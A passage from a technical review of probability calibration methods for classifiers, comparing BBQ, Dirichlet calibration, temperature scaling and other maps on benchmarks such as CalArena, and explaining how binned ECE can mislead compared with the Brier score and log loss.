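| 0.6 and 0.8 (no correction) | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.1875 | 0.1900 | 0.562 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 (merged) | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 | 0.611 |
| 0.55 and 0.85 (ideal map) | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.555 |

Merging removes a calibration error of 0.0025 but adds 0.0225 to the refinement error. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out that ECE with squared distances is the calibration part of the Brier score, with the true frequencies estimated from a histogram. ECE therefore leaves out the increase in refinement error, and the merged map and the ideal map get the same ECE.

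In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and replaced its confidence on every image with its overall accuracy on 10,000 calibration images. They kept the predicted class and divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes. This reduced the confidence-ECE from 0.094 to 0.002, whereas temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.026. Both methods left accuracy at 85.1 per cent. But the constant confidence raised the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275 and more than doubled the log loss, while temperature scaling lowered both. A paper that reported only ECE and accuracy would therefore have ranked the uninformative constant confidence first. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little else, and note that Guo and colleagues put their log-loss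 results in an appendix.

### The bias of binned ECE

Even as a measure of calibration alone, binned ECE has errors, one of which makes it too high. Even if every predicted probability is correct, the observed rate in a bin differs from the true rate by chance. ECE adds up the sizes of these gaps, so they cannot cancel between bins. *V-ECE* (2026) describes the calculation as fitting a histogram to the test data and measuring the distance to it on the same data, which gives a positive result even for a perfectly calibrated model.

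Expected calibration error (ECE) favours maps that merge predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated map spreads 1,000 test predictions evenly over ten bins, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Chance alone gives it an expected ECE of about 0.03. A map that returns 0.5 for every input is also perfectly calibrated, but it fills only one bin and has an expected ECE of about 0.01. The constant map therefore looks better by ECE, although its Brier score is worse, at 0.25 compared with 0.17.

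The opposite error, cancellation within a bin, mainly makes smooth maps look better calibrated than they are. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet network with Platt scaling and measured an error of about 0.02 in its confidence using 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) checked each output of histogram binning separately but used binned estimates for the smooth methods, and noted that this put histogram binning at a disadvantage.

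Which error dominates depends on the size of the test set, the number of bins and the true calibration error. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated predictions that resembled those of real networks but had a known calibration error. The upward bias was largest for well-calibrated models, which are the models one compares when evaluating recalibration methods. With fewer than 500 test examples, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of two points took more than 10,000 examples.

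Roelofs and colleagues used calibration measures to choose between histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling for ten image networks. Choosing by the usual ECE, with 15 bins of equal width, gave the right method for three of the ten, and choosing by an alternative gave it for seven. The alternative uses bins with equal numbers of examples and adds bins for as long as the observed rates keep rising with confidence. The comparison may favour it somewhat, because they determined the right method from fitted curves that also always rise. They suggest that bias in the usual ECE may have affected the conclusions of Guo and colleagues. No alternative removes the problem completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that without assumptions about the data, no estimator of the squared version of ECE is certain to approach the true value.

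BBQ's reputation rests largely on ECE. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues defined ECE and MCE in the paper that introduced BBQ, and BBQ beat isotonic regression only on these two measures. This is reasonable, since a method that aims at correct frequencies should score well on a measure of them. But both the method and the measure use average labels within groups of similar scores, so neither would show what is lost by grouping. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues conjectured that BBQ lowers ECE and MCE without reducing how well the scores separate the classes, but left the question for later work.

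### BBQ in the CalArena benchmark

The broadest evidence comes from *CalArena* (May 2026). Berta and colleagues collected predictions from existing repositories, fitted each calibration map on the held-out part and scored it on test data. Their seven benchmarks contain 1,791 dataset-model pairs. The classical tabular models are mainly logistic regression and decision-tree ensembles, along with two simple neural networks. The advanced tabular models are recent neural networks, several of them pretrained on many other tables. The vision models range from LeNet to modern transformers.

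The main criterion is the improvement in Brier score, meaning the test score before recalibration minus the score after. No map can lower refinement error, so any improvement comes from better calibration, apart from sampling noise. If a map discards information, that reduces the improvement. Berta and colleagues preferred the Brier score to log loss because a single confident mistake can make log loss infinite. They ranked the methods, including the uncorrected classifier, mainly by *win rate*, the share of the other methods that a method beats on an experiment, averaged over all experiments.

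They also report average gains, and the ranks in the next table are based on those. Each row compares 20 entries. The gains are multiplied by 100, so a gain of 0.10 means the Brier score fell by 0.001.

| Benchmark | Experiments | BBQ's rank on ECE | BBQ's rank on Brier score | BBQ's Brier gain | Largest Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular, two classes | 832 | 2 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
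| Advanced tabular, two classes | 314 | 2 | 15 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Vision, two classes | 13 | 1 | 17 | 0.69 | 3.48 |
| Classical tabular, many classes | 520 | 1 | 14 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Advanced tabular, many classes | 84 | 16 | 14 | −0.27 | 0.03 |
| Vision, many classes | 20 | 15 | 14 | 0.89 | 5.17 |

BBQ ranked first or second on ECE in four benchmarks but never ranked above 14th on the Brier score. The contrast is clearest in the classical tabular benchmark with many classes, where BBQ reduced confidence-ECE more than any other method but left the average Brier score unchanged and raised the log loss by 0.056. In the last two benchmarks, BBQ no longer led on ECE.

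For two-class problems, Berta and colleagues also report the Kuiper measure, which needs no bins. It adds up the differences between labels and predictions in order of score, then takes the gap between the highest and lowest values of the running total. BBQ ranked second on ECE in the two tabular benchmarks but 15th and 16th on the Kuiper measure. In the vision benchmark, it ranked third on the Kuiper measure. The measure may penalise step functions too heavily. On the classical tabular data, isotonic regression made the Kuiper error slightly worse, while a version that joins the centres of the steps with straight lines gave the second-largest improvement.

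Comparing the same two methods is a fairly direct test of whether steps are harmful, since both start from the same isotonic fit. Joining the steps raised the average Brier gain by 0.06 or 0.07 on all four tabular benchmarks, but plain isotonic regression did slightly better on the two vision benchmarks in the table. Steps therefore seem slightly harmful on tabular data, and they cannot explain most of the gap between BBQ and the leading methods.

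The evidence for averaging histograms is stronger. BBQ improved the Brier score more than a single equal-frequency histogram with ten bins did in five of the six benchmarks, and more than an equal-width histogram did in all six. In the two-class benchmarks, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration had the highest average win rates. All three are smooth maps with two or three parameters. On the classical tabular data, however, the best win rate was only about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the uncorrected classifier, so no method helped consistently.

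### Dirichlet calibration in the same benchmark

The next table shows the average improvements on problems with many classes, again multiplied by 100, so accuracy is in percentage points. SMS (structured matrix scaling) uses the full matrix with penalties that adapt to the amount of data.

| Method | Classical tabular, Brier | Classical tabular, log loss | Advanced tabular, Brier | Advanced tabular, log loss | Vision, Brier | Vision, log loss | Vision, accuracy |
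|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 4.09 | 53.69 | 0.00 |
| Vector scaling | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.00 | −2.59 | 4.83 | 49.19 | +0.62 |
| SMS | 0.63 | 2.16 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 5.17 | 57.67 | +0.83 |
| Dirichlet | 0.36 | 1.20 | −0.01 | −0.86 | 0.06 | 21.01 | −1.33 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | −0.04 | −7.27 | −0.06 | −3.18 | −10.12 | −762.82 | −4.39 |

On the classical tabular data, Dirichlet calibration was close to temperature scaling on the Brier score and better on log loss. The difference in log loss was well within the margins of error, which were above 2 for both methods, and on the advanced models temperature scaling had the better log loss. Those models needed little correction, as no method improved their Brier score by more than 0.0003.

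On the vision data, Dirichlet calibration achieved almost none of the available improvement and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Its Brier gain of 0.06 has a margin of ±3.84, so the results must have differed greatly between networks. Berta and colleagues used fixed settings, but when Kull and colleagues tuned the penalty for each network, Dirichlet calibration roughly matched temperature scaling on networks of the same kind. The vision result is a reason to be wary of the default settings. It does not show that a full matrix fails on images, because SMS has just as many parameters and came first, with a win rate of nearly 0.95.

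Methods sometimes rank differently by win rate than by average gain. On the classical tabular data, a small ensemble of decision trees used as a calibration map had the largest average Brier gain, 0.65 against 0.63 for SMS. But its win rate was no higher than that of several simpler methods, while SMS had clearly the highest win rate, almost 0.7. A few large improvements can raise an average without affecting most experiments.

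One-vs-rest methods can compete with SMS when there are only three classes, but with 1,000 classes nearly all of them made the predictions worse. The ImageNet benchmark has eight networks and leaves out Dirichlet calibration, matrix scaling and SMS, because fitting a million parameters would have taken too long. It also leaves out BBQ, which would have needed 1,000 separate fits for each network. These are the average gains of the methods that remained:

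| Method on ImageNet | Brier score | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.42 | 2.57 | 0.00 |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.33 | 4.10 | 0.00 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.32 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Platt scaling, one-vs-rest | 0.11 | 0.90 | −0.23 |
| Vector scaling | 0.00 | −4.28 | −0.11 |
| Isotonic regression, one-vs-rest | −1.46 | −461.61 | −1.01 |

Ensemble temperature scaling, the three-part mixture from *Mix-n-Match*, won almost every comparison on the Brier score but came third on log loss, so the ranking depends on the measure even when both measures are proper scores. The benchmark provides no evidence on whether a full matrix would have helped.

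### Fitting on logits or on probabilities

All methods in *CalArena* receive probabilities, even those that Guo and colleagues designed for logits. This could put the logit-based methods at a disadvantage because softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and limited numerical precision may round very confident predictions to exactly 0 or 1. To separate the two effects, Berta and colleagues fitted temperature, vector and matrix scaling on three inputs: log-probabilities, raw logits, and logits with the overall level subtracted directly, which avoids the rounding in softmax.

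For temperature scaling, the three versions gave the same Brier score to five decimal places. On the vision benchmark with many classes, the differences for vector and matrix scaling were within the margins of error. On ImageNet, where matrix scaling was too slow to run, removing the overall level helped. Vector scaling on raw logits never improved on the uncorrected classifier and did much worse than vector scaling on log-probabilities.

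The separate multipliers explain this. Suppose two classes have multipliers of 1.0 and 1.1. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but after vector scaling it raises the second class's odds relative to the first by a factor of e, about 2.7. With 1,000 multipliers, a fit can get many such effects wrong. This may partly explain why Guo and colleagues, who used raw logits, found vector scaling worse than a single temperature on ImageNet. The test did not include other calibration methods or tabular models, whose logits were not available.

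### Limits of the benchmark and other comparisons

*CalArena* tests methods at fixed settings, which is its main limitation for this comparison. This favours SMS, which needs no tuning, over Dirichlet calibration, which does. The ranking is realistic for users who won't tune anything, but it is a poor guide to what each method can achieve. The benchmark tests BBQ using only the implementation in the netcal software package, so a weakness in that code would look like a weakness of the method.

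Berta and colleagues also invented SMS, which ranked first on problems with many classes, and quadratic scaling, which was among the leaders on problems with two classes. They published the code and data, so others can check the results. A subtler concern is that they developed SMS while working with tabular data from the same repository. The advanced tabular and vision benchmarks are a better test in this respect. On average Brier gain, SMS came second on the tabular benchmark and first on the vision benchmark.

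For problems with many classes, the benchmark reports confidence-ECE but not classwise-ECE, which Kull and colleagues relied on for much of their case. The Brier score covers all classes, but it gives little weight to errors in small probabilities. If a model predicts 0.0001 for an event whose true probability is 0.01, the expected Brier score rises by only 0.0001, while the expected log loss rises by 0.036. Log loss is therefore also useful to anyone who needs accurate probabilities for rare events. For classical two-class models, smoothed isotonic regression ranked fifth on the Brier score but 19th on log loss, probably because it can still return exactly 0 or 1.

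These comparisons also leave out language models. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, a full matrix fitted on 200 multiple-choice questions lowered the ECE of three language models by 40 to 64 per cent and raised their accuracy by 1.5 to 3 percentage points. The questions have only four answer options, which makes this a much easier case than CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

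Most comparisons are by researchers who developed one of the methods being compared. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) instead tested five existing methods with 21 classifiers on two-class tabular data. It omitted BBQ and temperature scaling but included beta calibration, the two-class form of Dirichlet calibration. Beta calibration lowered the log loss in 67 per cent of cases, more often than any other method, and by 13.7 per cent on average. Venn–Abers prediction, which combines two isotonic fits for every new example, lowered it slightly more on average (14.2 per cent) but less often (63 per cent). Isotonic regression improved the average Brier score by 3.7 per cent but slightly worsened the average log loss.

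The good result for beta calibration agrees with *CalArena*. Venn–Abers prediction did less well there, ranking ninth on the Brier score in both two-class tabular benchmarks. Manokhin and Grønhaug also found that several strong models, such as CatBoost, usually had a lower log loss without recalibration. Part of that harm may have come from smaller training sets rather than the calibration maps, because they took the calibration examples out of the recalibrated models' training data.

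ECE can also mislead when used to compare classifiers. One of the 21 classifiers in their study always predicted the overall class frequencies. It had the best average rank on an index derived from ECE, but on log loss only three of the other classifiers tended to do worse.

### When the predicted class changes

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, which its defenders count as an advantage but which would be a drawback in a perfect map. If a map returns the true class frequencies for each prediction vector, choosing the class with the highest corrected probability gives the best accuracy possible from that vector, so accuracy can't fall below that of the classifier's original choice. Changing the class improves accuracy when the map corrects a real bias between classes, as SMS apparently did on the vision networks, where accuracy rose by 0.83 points with a margin of 0.48.

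An estimated map can also change the class by mistake, and the accuracy lost depends on how close the probabilities of the two classes were. If the true probabilities are 0.48 for cat and 0.46 for dog, switching from cat to dog loses two correct answers per hundred such images. If they are 0.90 and 0.05, it loses 85. Small errors in a map mostly affect close calls, but a badly overfitted matrix can change confident predictions as well. Whether the freedom to change classes is useful therefore depends on how well the map is fitted. SMS, Dirichlet calibration and unpenalised matrix scaling all fit a full matrix, yet their effects on accuracy in the vision benchmark ranged from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 4.4.

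Histograms, by contrast, change the predicted class by creating ties. Chidambaram and Ge found that histogram binning lowered their transformer's accuracy from 85.1 to 82.0 per cent, and isotonic regression lowered it to 83.8. In *CalArena*, equal-frequency histograms with ten bins reduced accuracy on ImageNet by 74 points. Coarse histograms cannot return high probabilities for rare classes, and here the highest possible is about 0.01. Each image also falls into the top bins of about 100 classes on average, so even a perfect classifier's first choice becomes hard to distinguish from the rest. BBQ uses finer histograms and mostly avoids this problem. Its average effect on accuracy was between −0.18 and +0.03 points in the six benchmarks that included it.

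Users sometimes care about something other than overall accuracy. If a missed tumour is much worse than a false alarm, the decision depends on whether the probability of a tumour exceeds some low threshold, and which class is most probable matters little. If a hospital has already tested and approved a classifier's decisions, a calibration map that changes some of them may require new tests, even if it raises accuracy on average. The hospital can instead keep the original class and report its corrected probability. This leaves the decisions unchanged but gives up the gain in accuracy, because the reported class will sometimes not be the most probable one after calibration.

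### Reasons to prefer confidence-ECE or classwise-ECE

A user may care about a weaker notion of calibration than the one proper scores measure. Confidence calibration is a reasonable target for a system that acts on its top class when its confidence is high and otherwise asks a person. If the threshold is 0.95, the operator wants at least about 95 per cent of the automatic decisions to be correct. The system does not use the probabilities of the other classes, so temperature scaling may be enough.

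Even here, a low confidence-ECE is not enough, because the constant confidence that Chidambaram and Ge describe would send either every image or none to a person. The confidences also have to separate likely successes from likely errors. A proper score applied to the event "the top class is correct" would measure this. Chidambaram and Ge recommend first choosing a loss that suits the application, then deriving the calibration error from it and reporting both.

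Confidence-ECE can also hide errors that differ between predicted classes. Suppose a classifier always has a confidence of 0.6. It predicts class 1 half of the time and is always right when it does. It predicts class 2 the other half of the time and is right in 20 per cent of those cases. Its overall accuracy is 60 per cent, so its confidence-ECE is zero. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* proposes calculating the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each predicted class, which gives 0.4 for both classes here. An operator who sees both the predicted class and the confidence needs this stricter measure.

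Classwise calibration matters when classes other than the most likely one can affect a decision. Kumar and colleagues imagine a patient with a 50 per cent chance of a benign tumour, a 10 per cent chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40 per cent chance of one of many other conditions. The doctor's decision may depend mostly on the 10 per cent, which confidence-ECE does not measure. *Taking a Step Back with KCal* reports a real case in which a classifier of brain-wave recordings had well-calibrated confidence after temperature scaling, but its probabilities for seizures were still badly off. The case for Dirichlet calibration is strongest in applications like this, and its lower classwise error on the same medical data supports that.

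Classwise-ECE is always small when there are many classes, because it averages over them. A class's binned error cannot exceed its actual frequency plus its average predicted probability. These bounds add up to 2 over all k classes, so classwise-ECE is at most 2/k. With 1,000 classes, even the worst possible classifier scores no more than 0.002, and a serious error in one class barely changes the average. A user who cares about particular classes should look at their errors directly, or use the version of Kumar and colleagues, which weights each class by its importance.
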